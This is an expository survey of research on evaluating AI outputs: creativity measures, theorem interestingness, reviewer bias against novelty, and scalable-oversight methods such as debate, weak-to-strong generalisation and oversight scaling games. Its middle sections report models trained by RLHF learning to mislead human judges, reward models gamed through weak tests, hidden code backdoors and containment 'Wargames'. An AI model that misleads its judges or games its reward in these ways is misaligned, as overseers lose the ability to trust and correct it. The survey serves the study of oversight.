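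These results don't contradict the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found, because the judges were small general-purpose assistants, whereas a reward model learns to predict preferences directly. The results show that a bias in preference data doesn't appear in every judge trained on such data, and that changing one word in the question can matter more than the bias.

### Four automatic measures of creativity

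Researchers have proposed several ways to measure creativity without asking people. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared four of them on three kinds of text:

- For creative writing, they used 150 plot summaries by people, labelled creative, and 150 by language models, labelled uncreative.
- For problem-solving, they used 573 unconventional solutions that put everyday objects to new uses, and conventional solutions generated by language models.
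- For research, they used 513 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference and 513 rejected ones, grouped by reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation to reduce the effect of those qualities.

The Creativity Index estimates how much of a text consists of phrases that don't appear in a large collection of web text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the words are to a language model. A third measure detects grammatical patterns common to many texts, such as the same sequence of nouns and verbs. The fourth is a language-model judge with a detailed rubric. The table gives each measure's average for the texts labelled creative, followed by its average for the others.

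| Measure | Plots | Problem-solving | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher is more creative) | 0.72, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher is more creative) | 7.03, 7.36 | 13.98, 14.11 | 8.62, 8.50 |
| Texts with a common pattern (lower is more creative) | 77%, 97% | 39%, 32% | 55%, 63% |
| Judge's score (higher is more creative) | 2.69, 2.02 | 3.02, 2.60 | 2.84, 2.85 |

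No measure worked well for all three. The Creativity Index separated the plots but not the solutions or papers, probably because people can express a new idea in familiar phrases. Even for plots, the result depended on phrase length. With one collection of web text, the gap between human and machine plots was 0.22 for five-word phrases but only 0.09 when the researchers averaged over lengths of five to 11 words.

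The judge did best overall, but it was unstable: its answers contradicted each other in about 20% of cases when the researchers asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional. The researchers counted a plot as passing if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots passed, all written by people, so the verdicts matched the labels 51% of the time.

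That figure understates how well the judge ranked plots, because the pass mark was too high for this judge. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the gap between the two groups' averages implies that a random human plot would outscore a random machine plot about 76% of the time. On research papers, a similar method matched the labels 54% of the time. The average scores there were almost identical, so changing the pass mark would be less likely to help.

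The labels are only rough guides to creativity. A program that detected machine writing would do very well on the plots without measuring originality, and conferences reject creative papers for many reasons. When annotators chose the more creative text in each of 30 pairs per dataset, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

Judges have done better at comparing ideas in a narrower setting. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, used problems of the same everyday kind. Their novelty judge compared solutions in pairs, and its ranking of 30 solutions correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by a majority of people. They also measured how varied a generator's ideas were by grouping ten possible next steps by meaning. The measure is zero if all ten express the same idea, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between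 two ideas. It agreed with people better than four simpler measures did about which generator had the wider range of ideas. But the variety of a generator's ideas doesn't show whether any particular idea is new or good.

### What makes a theorem interesting?

A larger test comes from mathematics, where proof checkers accept dull theorems as readily as important ones. A program that generates theorems therefore needs another way to choose which to keep. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, looked at the choices people had already made in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, put some on lists of notable theorems, and call some by name.

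Gangloff tested how well various criteria predicted these choices. The table gives the chance that each criterion ranks a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same branch of mathematics. Guessing would give 50%.

| Criterion | Main results | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Height of the chain of results it rests on | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
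| Later use in other proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Combination of features known when proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language-model judge that sees the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Combined features and judge | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

No single criterion did as well as the combination, and the combination did better still with the judge added. When the judge also saw the proof, it roughly matched the combined features on main results and named theorems, and did better on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on those lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and regard as landmarks. That knowledge will be less useful for judging a theorem that is not yet part of the canon.

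Mathematicians tended to select theorems that were new compared with earlier results in the library. But they were less likely to select statements with high perplexity, meaning those to which a general language model assigned low probability. A theorem can be new to mathematics and still use familiar words and symbols, so perplexity is a poor measure of mathematical novelty. Penalising every improbable text would also be a mistake, because it would penalise strange but important statements along with clumsy ones.

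The judge also worked on papers it couldn't have read. Gangloff gave it results from 1,418 papers that appeared after the models used were released, and asked it to pick out the ones stated in the introductions, a sign that the writers considered them important. The judge did slightly better on these papers than on papers from 2010 to 2018, although gaps in the older source files may explain the difference. A learned evaluator can therefore recognise important results in work newer than its training data, at least when that work resembles what came before.

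Definitions were harder to judge. They introduce the objects that theorems are about, so they come closer than theorems to changing a conceptual space. The judge ranked main definitions above others only 54.9% of the time. Rankings based on features available when a definition was written did so 60.9% of the time, and rankings based on later use did so 67.7% of the time. People may need to see what a definition makes possible before they can tell whether it is good.

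The combined features were also weak at telling a selected theorem from close variants, such as a special case or a slightly weaker version. Gangloff removed features that used the surrounding text, because authors write that text with the final theorem in mind. The remaining features identified the selected theorem in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing, and this small advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant. A generator may produce thousands of such variants, so an evaluator that is good at spotting important topics could still choose badly among them.

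### People underrate novelty too

A learned evaluator may only be repeating the judgements of the people who trained it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how experts judge new ideas in medical research grant proposals. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, and measured novelty by counting pairs of subject keywords that had not appeared together in earlier research. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

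Random assignment strongly supports the finding about reviewers' own fields. It gives weaker support to the finding about novelty, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The most novel proposals might have been weaker in ways that the reviewers noticed.

In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a research paper published in 2001 as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but not in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than their later success would suggest. Their citation counts varied more, so a reviewer who avoids novel work would avoid many failures but also miss some of the greatest successes.

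If reviewers are slow to value novel papers, an evaluator trained on their early decisions will learn to undervalue them too. Most preference data come from even quicker judgements, since an annotator usually reads two answers and immediately chooses one. Tests of evaluators have the same problem. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a judge that correctly rated an original paper highly would be marked wrong if the conference had mistakenly rejected it.

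### Do learned evaluators inherit the bias or make it worse?

Some image reward models appear to inherit a bias from the human preferences they were trained on. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that four such models tended to score more attractive faces higher. A fifth, ImageReward, was less affected, and its annotators' instructions had put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference. The instructions may influence how much of a bias gets into the data. However, some edits that made faces more attractive may also have improved the images in other ways.

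Learned evaluators can also pick up preferences that people don't share. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the writing styles of the language models that supplied many of their training examples. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which language-model judges gave predictable text higher scores than human raters did. This is some evidence that judges exaggerate people's preference for familiar text, though the effect in Nik Khah and Bahreini's own experiment was small.

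Low agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is worse than they are. The judge Lu and colleagues tested correlated at only 0.159 with reviewers' scores for a paper's contribution, and the best of the other models reached 0.234. But the judge read introductions, while reviewers had whole papers, and reviewers often disagree with one another. If two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.3, for example, even a judge that gave each paper the average score of all possible reviewers would correlate at only about 0.55 with any one of them. High agreement doesn't prove good judgement either. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that agreement with human ratings does little to validate a judge when those ratings are inconsistent.

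A bias shared by human reviewers and learned evaluators may do more damage in the evaluators. Scientists who lose a grant can apply to another panel with different tastes, and Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers often drew citations from other fields. A generator trained against one evaluator gets no second assessment, and training also makes it produce less of what that evaluator scores low. After enough training, it may rarely produce the unusual work that could have revealed the evaluator's mistake.

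To compare people fairly with a language-model judge, researchers would have both rate the same new papers, then wait several years to see which became influential. Using old papers would be quicker, but the model's training data might mention their later success. Gangloff's test on recent papers avoids that problem, but it measures what the papers' authors considered important, which may not be what other mathematicians come to value.

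## Can a weaker judge oversee a stronger system?

A reviewer who undervalues a novel paper can usually still follow its argument, but as AI systems improve, the people and models that judge them may face outputs they couldn't have produced and only partly understand. A programmer with ten minutes may have to approve code that would have taken her a week to write, or a small language model may have to grade answers to graduate physics questions. Methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system are called scalable oversight. They rely on checking an output being easier than producing it, which is true of only some tasks, and they have to work even when a wrong output looks right.

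### Wrong answers that look right

A generator that learns from human approval can gain more of it by being right, or just looking right, more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happens under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using two tasks with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

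The researchers trained the first model against two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of answers to this kind of question, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, the model's code earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

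Human judges then evaluated outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Verdicts that were wrong |
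|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the specific reward model, people ended up misjudging more than half of the answers, which is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort.

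When the researchers rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards had caused the misleading answers. The programming reward was especially easy to earn without solving the problem because it used only two tests, while the dataset had an average of 34 per problem. Developers with better rewards might see a smaller effect. The experiment also used small models and hurried judges.

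Looking inside the network didn't help either. Other researchers had developed a method that reads a model's internal activity, and it detected faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them. But on the model Wen and colleagues trained, it did little better than guessing.

### More time and the internet

Later work gave judges much more time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

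Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A person who confirms two true statements in an argument may start to trust its false conclusion. The effect persisted among later recruits, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

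Ten other people worked without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but their scores show that a good researcher could find most of the correct answers. The list of questions may have failed because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

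In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people were less likely to answer a factual question correctly if they had gone beyond one turn of conversation. This suggests that many simply gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

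Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 20, including five that the model gets wrong. Together they can score 80 without the person evaluating any arguments. If the next model also knows those five answers, the person no longer raises the score.

### Missing information and missing ability

A judge may fail because it can't work out whether an output is right, or because it hasn't seen the material it would need to tell. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, separated these causes by giving the same judges the same outputs with and without that material.

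In one example, a user asked a system that answers questions from retrieved passages what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages didn't give the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range per square foot.

A more capable judge would have had the same difficulty. The reply is correct unless the passages include a price, and a judge that sees only the reply can't tell whether they do, even if it knows about building costs.

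The researchers tested three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, the judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims that people had already labelled. The score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. In the other test, the judges quoted the errors they found in 300 answers. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged text that was wrong.

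| Test | Three judges without the material | Three judges with the material |
|---|---|---|
| Supported or unsupported claims (balanced accuracy) | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| Errors in answers (F1) | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |

On both tests, the worst judge with the documents beat the best judge without them. Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for missing documents, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

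The judge's ability still mattered on some tasks, where it had the information but apparently couldn't use it. The supporting material raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues, and only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents.

Extra material doesn't always help a judge. With only the most relevant 11% of a source, a judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. When the researchers swapped in the source for a different answer, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A judge of news summaries scored 0.769 with the original article, but only 0.618 when it also saw a good summary written by a person. Good summaries can select different facts, but the judge often objected to true sentences that the human summary had left out. On questions with only one right answer, showing the judge that answer did improve its verdicts.

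Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make outputs worse. In another experiment, language models revised their answers after a judge commented on them, and a program checked whether the answers met requirements such as a word limit. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. After comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the revised answers met only 70%. When the models were told to revise without any feedback, their answers met 87%, and when they were given an exact list of their failures, their answers met 90%.

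Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, an AI company. They recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm that the predictions came before the results. By their own count, only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set. Their comparison of judges with and without documents is more reliable than the theory behind those predictions, because it uses public datasets labeled by other people.

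### Critique, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalisation

Documents don't help a judge who can't understand them, so researchers have also proposed ways to make up for the judge's lack of ability. The simplest is critique, in which a second model, or another copy of the generator, lists the faults in an output and the judge only has to check the list. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries.

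When a critic lists no faults, the judge still has to decide whether the output has none or the critic missed them. The second possibility is realistic. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, which found that language models often couldn't show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could solve the same problem themselves.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds up a judge's ability in stages:

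1. People judge outputs on tasks that they can evaluate unaided, and developers train a reward model on their judgements.
2. Developers use the reward model to train an AI assistant for those tasks.
3. People use assistants of this kind to judge outputs on a harder task.
4. Developers train a new reward model on the assisted judgements, and the cycle begins again.

For example, someone who can judge a melody but not an orchestral score could use one assistant to check whether each instrument can play its part and another to play back the inner voices separately. The method depends on dividing the harder task into parts that a person can judge with help. This may work better for playability than for beauty. Each stage also adds a reward model that a generator can overoptimise, and an assistant's mistakes can affect the judgements that train the next one.

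Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on what the stronger model already knows. Developers train it on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope that it learns the task itself instead of copying the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the approach in 2023, measured success as the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

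Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels but would have reached 85% with correct ones. The strong model has then recovered 15 of the 25 points between 60% and 85%, or 60% of the gap.

In their experiments, strong models usually did better than the weak models that had supervised them, but they recovered much less of the gap when trained as reward models. A strong model may find the correct rule easier to learn than a supervisor's random mistakes, but it can learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, very well. Researchers need correct labels to calculate how much of the gap was recovered, so they can measure this only on tasks that someone can already judge.

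### Debate in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge chooses the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the idea that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

They supported it with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Limited" and "moderate" mean that the time and memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

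For example, suppose two debaters disagree about whether the first player can force a win in a board game of 40 moves, with 30 choices at each move. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to play, too many to examine, so the debaters play the game once, with the one who answers "yes" moving first. If the first player can force a win, a perfect debater on that side will win whatever the opponent does. The judge watches this one game and checks that every move is legal. Some games of this kind are as hard to solve as any problem in PSPACE, so the same approach covers every problem in that class.

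The result assumes that both debaters always find the best move and really compete, and that the judge always evaluates the final step correctly. It also assumes that the question can be reduced to a step the judge can check, which is true of a mathematical game but may not be true of an argument about economic policy.

Real debaters can't always find the best move, which may help a dishonest one. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate.

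Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which neither debater can do. If there is time to examine only one range, the honest debater must guess and will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. In this example the honest debater could show the judge the quick test, but many bad arguments have no such shortcut.

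Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules of debate in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025) so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check.

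In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Together these estimates imply that one claim in a thousand is false, which is correct. The prover can't gain by challenging any of them unless it can locate the factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that the debater's argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes to the estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument about ranges isn't stable, because raising every estimate from 99.9% to 100% turns "not prime" into "prime". A prover with a true claim therefore has to find a stable argument for it, and some true claims may not have one.

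### Debate in practice

The best-known positive results come from Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used two-choice questions about long passages that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. They also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. As advisers became stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

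These judges lacked information, and the debaters could quote from the passage, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judges the relevant sentences. Kumar and colleagues' finding that a judge needs only a small part of a source makes this more plausible.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, with weak language models judging stronger ones. Debate did better than consultancy when the adviser's side was chosen at random. When the judge couldn't see the passage, debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone. When judges had the same material as the debaters, the results were mixed, and debate was sometimes worse than no help.

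In another comparison, the adviser chose which answer to defend, as an AI system normally would. Here, debate had no consistent overall advantage, but it helped when the adviser was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern with people. In a separate experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, talked to a language model, and answered again. The model's initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

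Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance. But the arguments clearly helped when the model's initial answer was wrong.

Across both groups, people got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had started with the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model in effect corrected itself by supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. A stronger model might contradict itself less often, which would leave judges fewer chances to find the right answer this way.

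### Asking the experts to agree

In a debate, each system must defend its assigned answer even after the other makes a better argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the two systems switch answers. Each reads the other's argument, identifies the main point on which they differ, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

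The researchers took multiple-choice questions from three collections of expert-level problems and kept only those that exactly one of two strong models answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for each pair of strong models.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
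| Weak judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, model pair and question collection, and in eight of those the difference was too large to be explained by chance. One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%, and debate did no better than that on average. Debate also did worse than letting the models argue separately, so the exchange itself seems to have made the judge's task harder.

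Always accepting the stronger model's answer would have given 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution achieved. The new method beat this policy for one pair of models but fell well short of it for the other. Using the policy in practice would also require knowing which model was stronger on the questions at hand.

The weak judge contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607. Suppose the models agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 36% of the time, and disagree in the other 4%. A judge that accepts every agreed answer scores 62% if it decides the rest by coin toss and 64% if it decides them all correctly.

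The method is therefore closer to having two experts check each other's work than to having a weaker judge oversee them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and acknowledge that dishonest ones could defeat either method. With stronger judges, debate did better than disagreement resolution by about three percentage points. A judge who can follow the arguments may learn from watching each side defend its answer.

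### Oversight and the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap between judge and generator grows. They had language models play four games, with every model taking a turn as the overseer and as the opponent:

- In Debate, the overseer reads two opposing arguments and picks an answer.
- In Mafia, five players try to identify a sixth who is secretly working against them.
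- In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a deliberately hidden fault.
- In Wargames, the overseer tries to keep an AI system contained in a simulated story, and another model narrates the story and decides the outcome.

From the results, the researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer (G) and one as opponent (H). The ratings predict how often an overseer wins:

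P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. They expected a rising line with a flat section at each end, because a very weak model can't play the game at all and a model that already plays perfectly can't improve. The ratings roughly followed this shape in a simple counting game with a known best strategy. For the four oversight games, the researchers fitted lines to the ratings and used them to estimate the overseer's chance of success against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher.

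| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses in Debate will be right half the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds. The estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows, and Debate's approaches 50%.

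These estimates already allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model first oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed.

Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability raises either side's game rating by one point. The target is 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

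| Stages | Gap at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Two stages are best in this example. If the overseer had no advantage against an equal opponent, a single stage would succeed 9% of the time, and two stages only 6%. Dividing the gap into stages therefore helps only if the task already favours the overseer.

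General ability helped the two sides by different amounts. In Debate, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, ability raised the opponent's rating more than the overseer's. Recchia and colleagues suggest a less hopeful explanation for the Debate result. The questions didn't get harder as the models improved, so better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

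The percentages are rough estimates for simplified games. The models were instructed to deceive, and a system that deceived its overseers without being told to might behave differently. Engels and colleagues also measured only single stages and multiplied the results, which assumes that one stage doesn't affect the next. A model with a flaw that went undetected at one stage could be a worse overseer at the next than its rating suggests.

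## Does it help to let the evaluator change with the generator?

In most of the training experiments so far, the evaluator stayed the same while the generator changed. Developers could instead revise the evaluator as new outputs appear, so that a trick stops earning rewards soon after the generator starts using it. But an evaluator can also learn the wrong thing from the generator's outputs.

### A classifier retrained on its own program's images

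In *Breaking the Mould*, Correia, Machado and colleagues tried changing the evaluator along with the generator in an art program, well before developers used language models as judges. One part of the program evolved abstract images from formulas that give each point a colour. The other, a small neural network, learned to distinguish the program's images from about 26,000 human artworks, using 120 measurements such as contrast and symmetry. An image scored highly if the network classified it as a human artwork.

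After 30 evolutionary runs, the researchers added the successful images, minus near-duplicates, to the examples of the program's own work. They then retrained the network and began another round. An image that passed in one round therefore counted against similar images in the next.

| Round | Images that passed | Added to the program's examples | Runs that found any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,283 | 30,110 | 30 of 30 |
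| 2 | 1,426 | 250 | 22 of 30 |
| 6 | 1,105 | 433 | 21 of 30 |
| 8 | 191 | 31 | 7 of 30 |
| 13 | 842 | 352 | 17 of 30 |

The first round was easy because the network had seen only images made from random formulas. It also had to put every image into one of two classes, so an image unlike anything in either set could still pass as a painting.

Less encouragingly, round six was productive because the retrained network still mistook 28 of the program's old images for artworks, and evolution exploited the mistake. After the resulting images were added to the training examples, the number of such mistakes fell to three. The main attraction of an adaptive evaluator is that exploiting a flaw produces the examples needed to correct it.

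The images did change from round to round. Striped star shapes kept returning in different styles, minimal black-and-white images came and went, and the images in round 13 had more detail and effects of light. The researchers think the program "broke the mould" in that round, but they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and they based it on samples they had picked by hand.

The artworks were meant to keep the program close to things people value. But whenever the network misclassified an artwork as one of the program's images, the researchers removed the artwork and trained the network again. Over the 13 rounds they removed about 650, including works by Escher, Mondrian and Van Gogh. In the last round they removed four of Monet's paintings of Waterloo Bridge, which some of the program's new images resembled. As the program came closer to certain human art, that art stopped serving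 as an example of what to aim for. The researchers removed only about 2.5% of the collection, but over enough rounds a generator could gradually remove the standard it is judged by.

### Outputs that surprise an observer who learns

Rewarding an image for differing from earlier ones can also reward visual noise, which never repeats exactly. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in a way that excludes noise. They call a system open-ended to a particular observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable to that observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs.

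- The outputs are novel if, for every t and every later output T, there is a still later output T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- They are learnable if seeing more of them always reduces the error, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

For example, a listener's errors in predicting a program's melodies might look like this.

| Melodies heard so far | Error on melody 20 | Error on melody 50 | Error on melody 100 |
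|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The errors increase along each row, because later melodies are harder to predict, and decrease down each column, because experience helps. A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed, later noise is no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

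Hughes and colleagues count the successive versions of AlphaGo, a program that improved at Go by playing against itself, as open-ended for human players. Its moves surprised experts, who could improve by studying them but still lost to later versions. AdA, which learned to solve billions of variations on tasks in a simulated world, was open-ended for only about a month of training, because its novelty then began to level off.

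Neither condition requires the outputs to be good. Quality comes in only through the choice of error measure, which determines the features that the observer tries to predict. A listener who predicts only rhythm would find nothing new in a program that kept inventing harmonies. The observer learns, but Hughes and colleagues require the error measure that scores its predictions to be fixed in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the real outputs, make up its own, and declare any system open-ended.

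### Rewarding the speed of learning

Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, uses a related idea to steer an image generator. The generator is called the Creator, and a second network, the Appraiser, supplies the reward. In the simpler of two versions, they work with small black-and-white images:

1. The Appraiser tries to reconstruct a candidate image, and the program records the error, L₀.
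2. The Appraiser trains on that one image for a few steps, and the program records the new error, L_T.
3. The reward is based on the improvement, L₀ − L_T, and the Creator adjusts the image to increase it.
4. The program resets the Appraiser before the next candidate.

Suppose the error for a familiar digit falls from 0.02 to 0.01, while the error for an unfamiliar letter falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The reward is the drop in error, so the digit earns 0.01 and the letter earns 0.07. Random noise might go from 0.30 to 0.22 and earn 0.08, although the Appraiser has learned little about it. Ren therefore reduces the reward when the initial error is far from a target or the final error is high. Someone has to choose that target, which sets how strange an image should be.

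In tests, the adjusted reward ranked Korean and Greek characters above digits mixed with noise, even when the initial errors were similar. Ren also tried only pushing new images away from known digits, which made them unfamiliar, but the Appraiser couldn't learn them. The Creator's images became easier to learn and looked like strokes from an unknown script. However, the Appraiser supplied these measurements, and the Creator had optimised its images to raise the Appraiser's score.

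For colour images, the Appraiser learns to match a picture to its text prompt, and a setting called rank limits how much it can change. Ren checked these pictures with two other models. One tested whether a picture still showed the requested subject. The other measured how far the pictures that passed were from 1,000 ordinary outputs for the same prompt.

| Method | Pictures showing the subject | Median distance from ordinary outputs |
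|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 96% | 0.11 |
| Creator-Appraiser, rank 4 | 62% | 0.41 |
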